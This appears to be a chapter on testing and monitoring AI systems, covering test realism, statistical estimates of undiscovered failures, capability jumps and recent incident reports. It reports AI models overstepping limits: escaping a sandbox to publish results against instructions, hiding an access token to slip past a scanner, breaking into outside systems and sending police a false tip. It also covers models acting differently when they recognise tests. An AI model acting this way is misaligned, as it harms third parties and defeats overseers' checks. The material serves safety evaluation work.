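A failure found in an artificial situation may never occur in real use. Tests can also miss real failures, because a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested. Repeating the test in a more realistic form helps to distinguish these errors from genuine results.

| Artificial version | Realistic version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
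| Fails | Fails | The failure is probably real |
| Fails | Passes | The situation caused the failure, or the model missed the opportunity |
| Passes | Fails | The model may have recognised the artificial test |
| Passes | Passes | The model is safe in this situation, or it recognised both tests |

Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) made this comparison for reward hacking in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, giving the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from real use. On average, the share of comparisons in which audit transcripts were judged more realistic than real ones rose from 4.6 to 32.8 percent, while the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. This is good evidence that the hacking was not just a product of crude scenarios. It is not conclusive, because real transcripts were still judged more realistic about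 two times in three, and the codebases in *Audit tools of the trade* did lower the scores.

For a suspected false pass, the most direct evidence comes from changing the model's awareness of being tested while keeping the situation the same. Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can do this by suppressing the signals associated with testing. *Tim Hua's Shortform* reports that when Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, misaligned responses sometimes became more common. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card which found that suppressing awareness moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while random changes to the model's internal state had substantially smaller effects. This partly answers the objection that any such interference might make a model behave worse.

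*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites two less worrying findings: reasoning models' statements about being in a test had little effect on what they did, and recognising a test is a separate ability from acting on that recognition. If a model passes a test but remarks that "this looks like a test", the remark is a reason to investigate the result, but not enough to reject it.

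When a model passes every version of the test, rescoring its answers can't show how it will behave afterwards, because two models can give the same answers throughout a test and then behave differently. The shop also can't look inside a model it rents from another company. Even methods that use a model's internals did not let investigators reliably identify the sandbagging models in Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025).

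Developers and evaluators sometimes decline to draw a conclusion. Anthropic said it did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three kinds of extreme scenario, including blackmail, because the model's outputs had often identified the scenarios as tests (quoted in Willison, 2025). *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

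## Estimating how many failures are left to find

Once staff have checked their findings, the shop has a list of confirmed failure modes and must decide whether to keep looking. The decision depends on what the search has missed, which nobody can count directly. Statistical methods can estimate how often the assistant fails, how likely the next failure is to be of a new kind, how many kinds of failure there are, or how dangerous the worst input will be. Each method relies on assumptions that often don't hold in tests of AI systems.

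### The rule of three

Suppose staff send the assistant 3,000 e-mails and find no failures. If the assistant fails on a share p of all e-mails, the chance of 3,000 clean results is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, or roughly e^(−3000p). This drops to 5 percent when 3,000p is about 3. A failure rate above 3/3,000 would therefore have produced at least one failure in 95 percent of such tests. This gives the *rule of three*:

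95% upper bound on the failure rate = 3 / number of tests, if none failed

The bound here is 1 in 1,000. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero. But for a product with ten million uses a day, that bound allows up to 10,000 failures a day. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need 30 million tests without a failure.

The rule doesn't require a list of failure modes, because it covers any failure the judge can recognise. It assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use and that the judge catches every failure. If staff wrote 30 e-mails and sent each one 100 times, they sampled only 30 situations, so up to about 10 percent of situations could still go wrong. If the judge misses half of all failures, the bound doubles to 1 in 500. The bound does not cover a harm that the judge never recognises, such as the overheating charger.

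One way to make tests resemble real use is to build them from real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. After release, they compared their predictions with the new model's behavior in real conversations.

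Williams and colleagues also calculated how common an undetected type of misbehaviour could be, given that an audit of about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4 found no new types. With a perfect audit, the rule of three would put the upper bound for any one type at about 1 in 233,000 replies. They assumed instead that the audit would catch a new type only if it appeared at least ten times, and that there were no more than ten new types, which gave a bound of about 1 in 35,000. At ten million replies a day, a type just below that bound would occur nearly 290 times a day.

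There is little evidence that the audit would catch such a type of failure. In a check on past data, it found one behaviour that was new in GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. That behaviour was fairly common, whereas a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

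### Why an attack's success rate is not a frequency in use

Adversarial search, by design, violates the assumption that tests resemble real use. If the shop's search program ends with 500 e-mails, 300 of which get a forbidden refund, real customers might still send such an e-mail only once a year, or a thousand times a day if somebody posts the trick online.

Williams and colleagues' data show how large the gap can be. OpenAI's usual tests include prompts it selected because they had caused failures before. The table compares GPT-5.4's results on those prompts with its results in real conversations.

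| Type of forbidden content | Failures on selected prompts | Failures per 100,000 replies in use |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 |

The failure rate on selected prompts was more than 1,200 times the rate in use for violence, but about 60 times for sexual content, so no single factor would convert one rate into the other. The selected prompts produced no failures for non-violent wrongdoing, although such failures did occur in use.

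Simulated conversations predicted changes better than selected prompts did. In 13 cases, the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them and the selected prompts in 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation's estimates of the rates themselves were no better overall than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model. Its worst error was for the calculator behaviour, which it estimated at 1.7 per 100,000 replies when the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

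A search can concentrate on failures and still estimate their probability if it tracks how much its selection favors them. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts and keep those with the worst results, for example the worst tenth. They generate variations of these prompts with results at least as bad, keep the worst tenth of those, and repeat until enough prompts reach the severity of interest. If 40 percent reach it after three steps, the estimated probability that a random prompt would reach it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 4 in 10,000.

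With as few as 200 test runs, this method estimated how often models write extremely long answers. But the random prompts were generated by a mathematical rule for combining word fragments, so they don't resemble what customers write. Eshra and colleagues present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, and warn against treating them as estimates of how often customers would get such answers.

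### The chance that the next failure is of a new kind

After a search has found some failures, the owner may want to know whether more searching would reveal new modes or only more examples of the old ones. Suppose staff have confirmed 400 failures and grouped them into 60 modes, and 24 of those modes contain a single failure. The *Good–Turing estimate* is

chance that the next failure is of a new mode ≈ modes seen once / failures found = 24/400 = 6%

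We can see why by imagining that a failure picked at random from the 400 was the last one found. It would have revealed a new mode only if no other failure belonged to that mode, which is true of 24 of the 400.

Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, according to the statistician I. J. Good. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied it to software testing by treating a *fuzzer*, a program that feeds generated inputs to software, like an ecologist looking for new species. A species here is a kind of input, defined for instance by which parts of the software it runs. If the fuzzer has tried a million inputs and seen 50 species exactly once each, the chance that the next input belongs to a new species is about 50 in a million. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) adds that if the fuzzer has found no errors, this figure is also an upper bound on the chance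 that the next input will expose one, because an input that exposed an error would belong to a new species.

Böhme's calculation counts all inputs, but the shop's counts failures, so the 6 percent is a share of future failures, not of future e-mails. If the assistant fails on 1 e-mail in 1,000, about 6 e-mails in 100,000 would reveal a new failure mode.

The estimate assumes that failures are drawn independently from a fixed source, but most automated searches change as they learn. Suppose the program discovers that forged notes work and collects another 3,600 failures of that kind. The estimate falls from 6 percent to 24/4,000, or 0.6 percent, although the shop has learned nothing about the modes it hasn't found. A search that rewards novelty raises the estimate, because it moves on soon after finding each mode and leaves many with only one example. The shop would do better to apply the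 formula to failures from a random sample of old customer e-mails.

The result also depends on how staff group the failures, since narrower groups leave more modes with a single example. The 6 percent could come from one fairly common mode or a hundred rare ones, so the shop needs a different method to find out how many there are.

### Comparing what two searches found

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and later counting the marked fish in a second catch. Testers can use this method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate the number of failures from two separate searches.

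Suppose people find 40 failure modes in the refund assistant and a program finds 60, with 12 on both lists. The program found 12 of the people's 40 modes, or 30 percent. If it found the same share of all the modes that exist, its 60 are 30 percent of the total:

total number of modes ≈ 40 × 60 / 12 = 200

The two searches together found 40 + 60 − 12 = 88 different modes, which leaves about 112 unseen.

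Even if every assumption holds, this figure is rough, because the overlap could easily have been 9 or 15 by chance instead of 12, which would give an estimated total of 267 or 160. A more serious problem is the assumption that the program is equally likely to find a mode whether or not people found it. In every row of the table, 200 modes really exist, people find 40 and the program finds 60.

| Situation | Found by both | Estimated total | Estimated unseen | Really unseen |
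|---|---|---|---|---|
| The searches are independent | 12 | 200 | 112 | 112 |
| Both are blind to the same 100 modes | 24 | 100 | 24 | 124 |
| They look in different places | 4 | 600 | 504 | 104 |

In the second row, 100 of the modes cause harms that neither the people nor the program's judge would recognise. The estimate covers only the other 100, so the owner would wrongly conclude that the search was almost finished. In the third row, half the modes appear only in long conversations and half only in single e-mails. People find 36 of the first kind and 4 of the second, while the program finds 5 of the first and 55 of the second. Because the two sets of findings overlap so little, the estimated total is three times the true one.

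A similar problem in software engineering suggests that shared blind spots are likely. Engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and letting the versions vote on each answer. This works well only if the versions fail on different inputs. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains why they often fail on the same ones. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) describes an experiment in which researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

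Failure modes probably vary in how hard they are to find in the same way. People and programs will both find the obvious ones and tend to miss the obscure ones, which makes the estimated total too low. The shop can reduce the risk of overestimating by giving both searches the same tools, the same access and the same range of situations. An estimate of 200 would then more likely be too low than too high.

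### Forecasting rare behaviour from elicitation probabilities

The rule of three uses only the fact that every test passed, not how close each one came to failing. Two e-mails may both get a correct reply today, although one would fool the assistant once in 1,000 attempts and the other once in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this difference to predict failures that have not yet happened. The method starts from each input's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the behaviour being studied.

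1. The tester draws a sample of inputs from the mix expected in use and measures the elicitation probability p of each one.
2. The tester converts each p into a score, −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A higher p gives a higher score.
3. For the ten highest scores, the tester plots the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least that high. According to *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, these points should approach a straight line for many kinds of data: log(share) = a × score + b, where a is negative.
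4. The worst of n inputs is roughly the top 1 in n. The tester therefore sets the share to 1/n and solves for the score, which gives −(log n + b)/a.
5. The tester converts the score back into a probability, p = e^(−e^(−score)).

Suppose the shop tests 1,000 e-mails for forbidden refunds. The line in this example goes through two points instead of ten, to keep the arithmetic short.

| Position among all e-mails | Elicitation probability | Score |
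|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 (measured) | 0.01% | −2.22 |
| Top 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 0.1% | −1.93 |
| Top 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 0.56% | −1.64 |
| Top 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% | −1.36 |

The line through the two measured points has a = −8.0 and b = −22.4. For 100,000 e-mails, log n is 11.5, so the forecast score is −(11.5 − 22.4)/(−8.0) = −1.36, which corresponds to a probability of about 2 percent. Staff should therefore expect one of the 100,000 customer e-mails to obtain a refund about that often. A fraudster who sent it 50 times would have a 64 percent chance of at least one refund. Staff would probably have seen no failures if they had collected only one answer to each of their 1,000 e-mails.

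Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 requests for each substance, and the researchers used samples of 100 to 1,000 to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but some missed by much more, which raised the average error to a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250.

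Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a developer feel safe. The straight-line method underestimated the true value in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method. An unbiased method would underestimate half the time, so the straight-line method tends to overestimate.

Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate without collecting thousands of answers. This measure misses answers that give the same information in other words. A smaller experiment counted any answer containing a key piece of information. In 75 percent of cases there, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

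The method requires somebody to name the behaviour first, so it can forecast how a known failure will grow with use but can't reveal a new one. The test inputs must also come from the same mix as the inputs in deployment, and that mix changes when attackers adapt or customers find new uses for a product. The largest deployment that Jones and colleagues simulated was about a thousand times the size of the test sample. A forecast for billions of uses would have to assume that the line stays straight far beyond that range.

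#### Cheaper measurements and the effect of rewording

Measuring a 1 in 10,000 probability of failure by repetition takes tens of thousands of answers to a single input. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs fewer. The researchers altered a model's internal state to make an unsafe version that fails more often, then collected answers from that version and corrected for the change. If the original model would write a certain harmful answer once in a million attempts and the unsafe version once in a hundred, that answer counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. The method matched estimates from ordinary repetition while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

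Their results also show that checking a single answer to each question can miss most of the questions a model sometimes answers harmfully. When the researchers took only Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer to each of 313 harmful questions, 1.6 percent of the answers were harmful. When they collected 10,000 answers to each question, 74 percent of the questions got at least one harmful answer.

Small changes in wording had large effects. The model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia. For the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings, the chance was 19 percent. The shop therefore can't measure the risk for one version of an e-mail and assume that the next customer's version is equally safe.

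Angell and colleagues then used probabilities from 30 percent of their reworded questions to forecast the worst case among the other 70 percent, and the forecasts were close. But they split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same question could fall on both sides, and the test doesn't show that the forecasts would work for new subjects. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which the shop doesn't have. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes another way to measure individual probabilities and suggests using those probabilities in Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

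### The limits of testing for extreme reliability

Aircraft engineers faced a similar gap between testing and use decades ago. Regulators wanted some flight-control equipment to have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, calculated how long it would take to confirm such high reliability by testing. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails on average once in ten billion hours. Testers would wait more than a million years for one failure if they ran a single copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

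Combining several programs does not avoid the need for this much testing. If three versions vote and each fails on one input in a million, the chance that at least two fail together is about 3 in a trillion, provided their failures are independent. But proving they are independent to that degree would take as much testing as proving the whole system reliable.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person should believe after a long run without failures. For somebody with no other evidence, they derived the formula

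chance of lasting a further time t = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

where t₀ is the time the system has already run without failing. After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. Applied to the shop's 3,000 clean e-mails, the formula gives an even chance that the next 3,000 will also be clean, but only a 0.03 percent chance that the next ten million will be.

A stronger claim needs strong evidence from elsewhere, such as a very simple design or a long record with nearly identical products. A new language model seldom has either. Repairs also weaken the existing evidence, because a repair can introduce a new fault, and engineers can rule that out only by running the repaired system for a long time.

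The main reply, which Butler and Finelli conceded, is that testers can run some systems much faster than people use them. If a system receives one input a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, the same level of reliability takes about 16 months to test. They did not think this helped with flight control, where the software handles ten or more inputs a second. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

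Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the question after computers had become much faster and cheaper. They agreed that engineers could now simulate far more testing, but the limit was now whether anyone could trust the simulated environment and the program that checked the answers. They also denied having set a fixed numerical ceiling on what testing can establish, which depends on the system, the available evidence and the budget.

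The exception for fast testing partly applies to language models. A developer can run thousands of identical copies at once, so the main limit on running 30 million short tests is money. Checking the answers is harder, because a judge that wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of good replies would produce 30,000 false alarms for people to review.

The shop doesn't need such proof for £80 refunds, since it can afford an occasional mistake. For systems whose failures could kill people, Littlewood and Strigini saw few options when the evidence falls short of the requirement. The developer can release the system with limited confidence or withhold it, or society can openly accept a weaker requirement, which they regarded as a political decision about acceptable risk.

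## Delays between a new ability, the harm and the safeguard

An estimate of the remaining failures applies to one version of a system and one pattern of use. If the shop moves its assistant to a more capable model, a trick that only confused the old model may start to work, and the earlier estimate no longer holds. Developers therefore have to keep searching for failures as abilities grow, and two delays determine how much time they have.

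The *harm delay* is the time between a new ability and the harm people expect from it. The *safeguard delay* is the time from the new ability until the developer has listed the new failures and protected against them. Suppose an update in March lets the refund assistant read photographs of receipts, and fraudsters start sending edited photographs in September. The shop loses nothing if staff add a check for forged photographs in June, but it pays false claims for three months if they add the check in December.

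### GPT-2 and the expected flood of fake news

OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May and August, and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain that OpenAI feared people would use the larger models to write fake news, impersonate others by e-mail and automate abuse on social media.

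GPT-2 could write news text that readers often found credible. Researchers at Cornell University had it continue a *New York Times* article and picked the most readable results. Readers found the text from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 percent of the time. For the two larger versions, the figure was around 75 percent, close to that for real articles.

OpenAI monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation and found people discussing misuse, but almost nobody attempting it. These people showed little technical understanding. OpenAI thought press coverage had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May. It could not see what skilled, government-backed groups were doing, though it knew that several governments had experimented with language models.

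Solaiman and colleagues also noted that the model needed a lot of human supervision to produce consistently convincing messages, and that nobody had yet built a simple public service for producing text in bulk. They expected such a service to make misuse much easier but could not predict when it would appear.

Organised attempts did come later. Since 2024, OpenAI has reported banning accounts that used ChatGPT for covert influence campaigns. In August 2024, it described an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to write short social media comments and articles for websites posing as news outlets. Most of the social media posts that OpenAI identified drew few or no likes, shares or comments.

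The model had made the text easy to produce, as people feared in 2019, but the operators still had to find readers. But OpenAI's reports cover only campaigns the company noticed on its own service, so they can't show what operators do with models they run themselves.

### Smooth progress and sudden abilities

Developers could more easily plan for the delay between a new ability and the harm it causes if they could predict when the ability would appear. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) argues that developers can predict a model's overall performance but not its specific abilities.

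Developers measure a language model's overall performance by its *loss*, which is lower the better the model predicts text. When they increase a model's size, training data and computing power together, the loss falls along a predictable curve. Particular abilities may not follow such a curve. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1 percent of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version was correct 8 percent of the time, and the 175-billion-parameter version 80 percent. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the conditions on a particular day.

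Some abilities also stay hidden until somebody asks for them. The researchers gave language models short descriptions of defendants from a county in Florida and asked whether each would reoffend. Nobody had designed the models for this, and the researchers thought nobody should use them for it. The largest model was right 63 percent of the time, compared with 66 percent for COMPAS, a commercial program built for the purpose. When the descriptions included race, the model was 2.21 times as likely to wrongly predict reoffending for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

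*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes the main objection, which is that some of the jumps come from how researchers score answers. An answer to an addition problem earns a point only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³. Under these assumptions, GPT-3's scores correspond to the following rates per digit.

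| Version of GPT-3 | Whole answer right | Each digit right (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6 billion parameters | under 1% | under 22% |
| 13 billion | 8% | 43% |
| 175 billion | 80% | 93% |

The right-hand column rises much more evenly. A developer who had measured single digits would have seen the improvement coming.

Later evidence suggests that this explains some jumps but not all. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues found that performance on some benchmarks was no better than guessing until a model's loss fell below a certain point, even with a score that gives partial credit.

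The objection is more useful for forecasting than for reassurance, because many harms are all-or-nothing. For example, an attack that gets nine-tenths of the way into a server steals nothing. Testers should therefore record how far each failed attempt got, since the harm may appear suddenly even if the partial scores rise steadily.

### From cyber test scores to real attacks

Allowing an AI agent more tries at each step can sharply raise its chance of completing a long cyberattack, even if its skill stays the same. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and the agent succeeds at each step half the time. With one try per step, the whole attack works about once in a million attempts (0.5²⁰). With three tries, each step succeeds 87.5 percent of the time and the whole attack works 7 percent of the time. With ten tries, the attack works 98 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that failed tries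 have no consequences, so a guardrail that stops the agent after its first forbidden attempt would remove most of the advantage.

Models' scores on cyber tests rose before the attacks occurred. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) found that models completed just over 10 percent of apprentice-level cyber tasks in early 2024 and about 50 percent by late 2025. In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude against roughly thirty organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work.

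Companies had expected this harm, in which people use AI to attack others. In 2026, models also broke into real systems when nobody had asked them to. Besides OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during Anthropic's tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately switched on internet access and asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

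| When it happened | What happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic detects a state-sponsored group using Claude for attacks | November 2025 |
| January 2026 | An early Claude Opus 4.6 enters an outside system during a test | September 2026 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's test agents break into Hugging Face | July 2026 |
| Before 30 July 2026 | Claude models enter outside systems in three other test incidents | 30 July 2026 |
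| Before 4 August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 acts outside the institute's test | 4 August 2026 |

The January case shows that a failure can go unnoticed for months in a company's own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first review found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across that set in August while collecting transcripts to share with METR.

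Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and selected 9.2 million transcripts, or 2 percent, for Claude to review. Claude found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is some evidence that the search works, but four incidents are few, and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. A filter based on internet access would also miss a serious failure that happened entirely inside the company's network.

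### When an expected harm has not come

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks accumulates slowly. Governments may commit to measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for firm evidence.

Each year without the feared harm sharpens disagreement about why it hasn't happened. Some people conclude that the fear was mistaken, others that the safeguards worked, and others that the harm has yet to occur. All three explanations imply that there would be no harm so far, so its absence hardly helps to choose between them.

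As an example with invented numbers, suppose somebody thinks the three explanations equally likely. The chance of a quiet year is 98 percent if the fear was mistaken, 80 percent if safeguards are working and 70 percent if the harm is late. After one quiet year, the probabilities of the explanations barely change, to 40, 32 and 28 percent. Now suppose that anyone could download an equally capable model with no safeguards throughout that year. If only safeguards had been preventing the harm, a quiet year would then have been unlikely, say 10 percent. The probabilities would instead become 55, 6 and 39 percent. A quiet year is much more informative in the second case because the safeguards are absent and everything else is the same.

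| Explanation | Observations that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The fear was mistaken | Capable people have had an unprotected model for years and do no better with it than without it |
| Safeguards worked | Attempts fail on protected models but succeed on unprotected ones of similar ability, or harm rises when a developer removes a safeguard |
| The harm is late | Somebody can name the missing ingredient, and attempts increase once it becomes available |

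Safeguards can't explain much about how far GPT-2 was misused after November 2019, because anybody could then download the largest version. The fear of misuse was probably exaggerated for that model. For language models in general, the attempts at misuse came late. OpenAI said in 2019 that reliable output and an easy service were still missing. Both are now widely available, and organised campaigns use them. It is less clear how much harm those campaigns do. OpenAI's bans show that people tried to misuse its models, but they are weak evidence that safeguards prevent harm, because the banned users may have moved to another model.

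For a harm as severe as an engineered pandemic, nobody can wait for such observations. Developers have to look for earlier signs, such as failed attempts or large gains in controlled tests with harmless substitutes.

### OpenAI's long-running model

Limited use inside a company can reveal failures before the public encounters them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture about distances between points. When staff began using it, it behaved in ways that OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had not captured.

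In one case, OpenAI gave the model a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only on Slack, an internal chat service. The contest's own instructions were to post results on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model followed those instead. It searched for an hour, found a weakness in its sandbox and published its results. Earlier models had given up at this point.

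In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after spotting an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them only while its program was running, so the scanner never encountered the whole string. The model openly explained that this was to get round the scanner.

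A guardrail that checks one action at a time is badly suited to detecting this behaviour, because each step can look acceptable by itself. OpenAI paused internal use of the model and made four changes.

1. It built tests from the failures it had observed.
2. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks.
3. It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work and alert the user.
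4. It gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

To check the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model had permission to stop, which timed out before it took effect. OpenAI then restored limited access and observed no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

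The account is good evidence for limited, monitored use, which found a problem that the fixed tests had missed. It is weaker evidence that the repair worked, because OpenAI gives no counts and acknowledges that a rerun may not reproduce the misbehaviour. The rerun also used the kinds of failure that had shaped the new safeguards.

A critic writing as thezvi praised OpenAI for the pause but objected that the company had mostly learned to catch the model's attempts, without removing the tendency to make them. On this view, a developer who patches failures one at a time should expect a more capable model to find ways out that nobody anticipated. OpenAI did change the model's training, but forgotten instructions can't explain the behavior of a model that described how it was evading a scanner. The criticism gained further support within about a day of this account, when OpenAI disclosed its role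 in the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened in tests where it had not been using such monitoring.

### The false police tip

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes four kinds of unintended action by Claude models. The models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

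Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes a web form that a model submitted. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms in general. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty and sent the tip.

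Five carefully chosen prohibitions on what an agent could do on a website did not stop Claude from submitting a false tip when it encountered an ordinary web form. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed most of the cases in its report to persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The tip does not fit that pattern, because Anthropic thought the model had only been producing example content. A search for persistent agents would probably have missed it.

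The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) gives the dates of the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the tip |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July | The model submits the tip, and the police site marks it as spam | 0 |
| 28 September | Anthropic discovers it and shuts down the testing process | 72 |
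| 7 October | Anthropic tells the police | 81 |
| 9 October | Anthropic publishes its report | 83 |

Detection took 72 of the 81 days before the police knew. Faster reporting would have saved nine days at most, so better monitoring would have helped much more. (Anthropic's own report gives 8 October as the date it told the police, as Bot Mutiny notes.)

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also built tools that, in its tests, blocked every case in the report. Like OpenAI's rerun, that result is evidence that the known failures won't recur in the same form. Cutting the connection also protects against unknown failures, but only during internal evaluations, because customers' agents still need the internet.

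### What to do after release

In **staged access**, a developer gives a new version to a few users, watches what happens, and then widens access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) explains that the time between stages is for monitoring misuse and studying possible harms, which usually takes weeks or months. Staging works only while the developer controls the model. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service, and somebody leaked the model itself 12 days later.

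The rule of three helps set the size of each stage. Suppose the shop receives 500 e-mails a week and sends 5 percent of them to a new version of the assistant. After a week, 25 e-mails without a failure would rule out only failures that affect more than about one message in eight. To rule out a failure that affects one in 200, the shop needs 600 e-mails, which would take 24 weeks at that rate. The shop could sensibly run the new version at 5 percent for a week, to catch the most common failures while few e-mails are exposed to them, and then at 50 percent for two and a half weeks.

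The shop needs a monitor that follows all the payments to one customer or address over several weeks, because each refund may look correct on its own. The monitor must also be able to stop the assistant. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task so that the agent can't try again, and alerts a person.

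The shop can measure its detection delay by planting a harmless failure, such as a forbidden refund to an employee's card, and timing how long somebody takes to notice. If nobody has noticed after ten days, a real failure of that kind would probably last at least that long.

**Grouping real conversations.** The shop can group all its customer conversations the same way it groups confirmed failures, and staff can look for groups that are new or growing. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a tool of this kind, helped the company find a network of accounts producing search-engine spam, although no single conversation looked like abuse. Grouping is the shop's most direct way to find the overheating charger. Thirty polite complaints spread over a month become one group labelled "charger gets hot", and an employee can recognise the danger without having listed it in advance.

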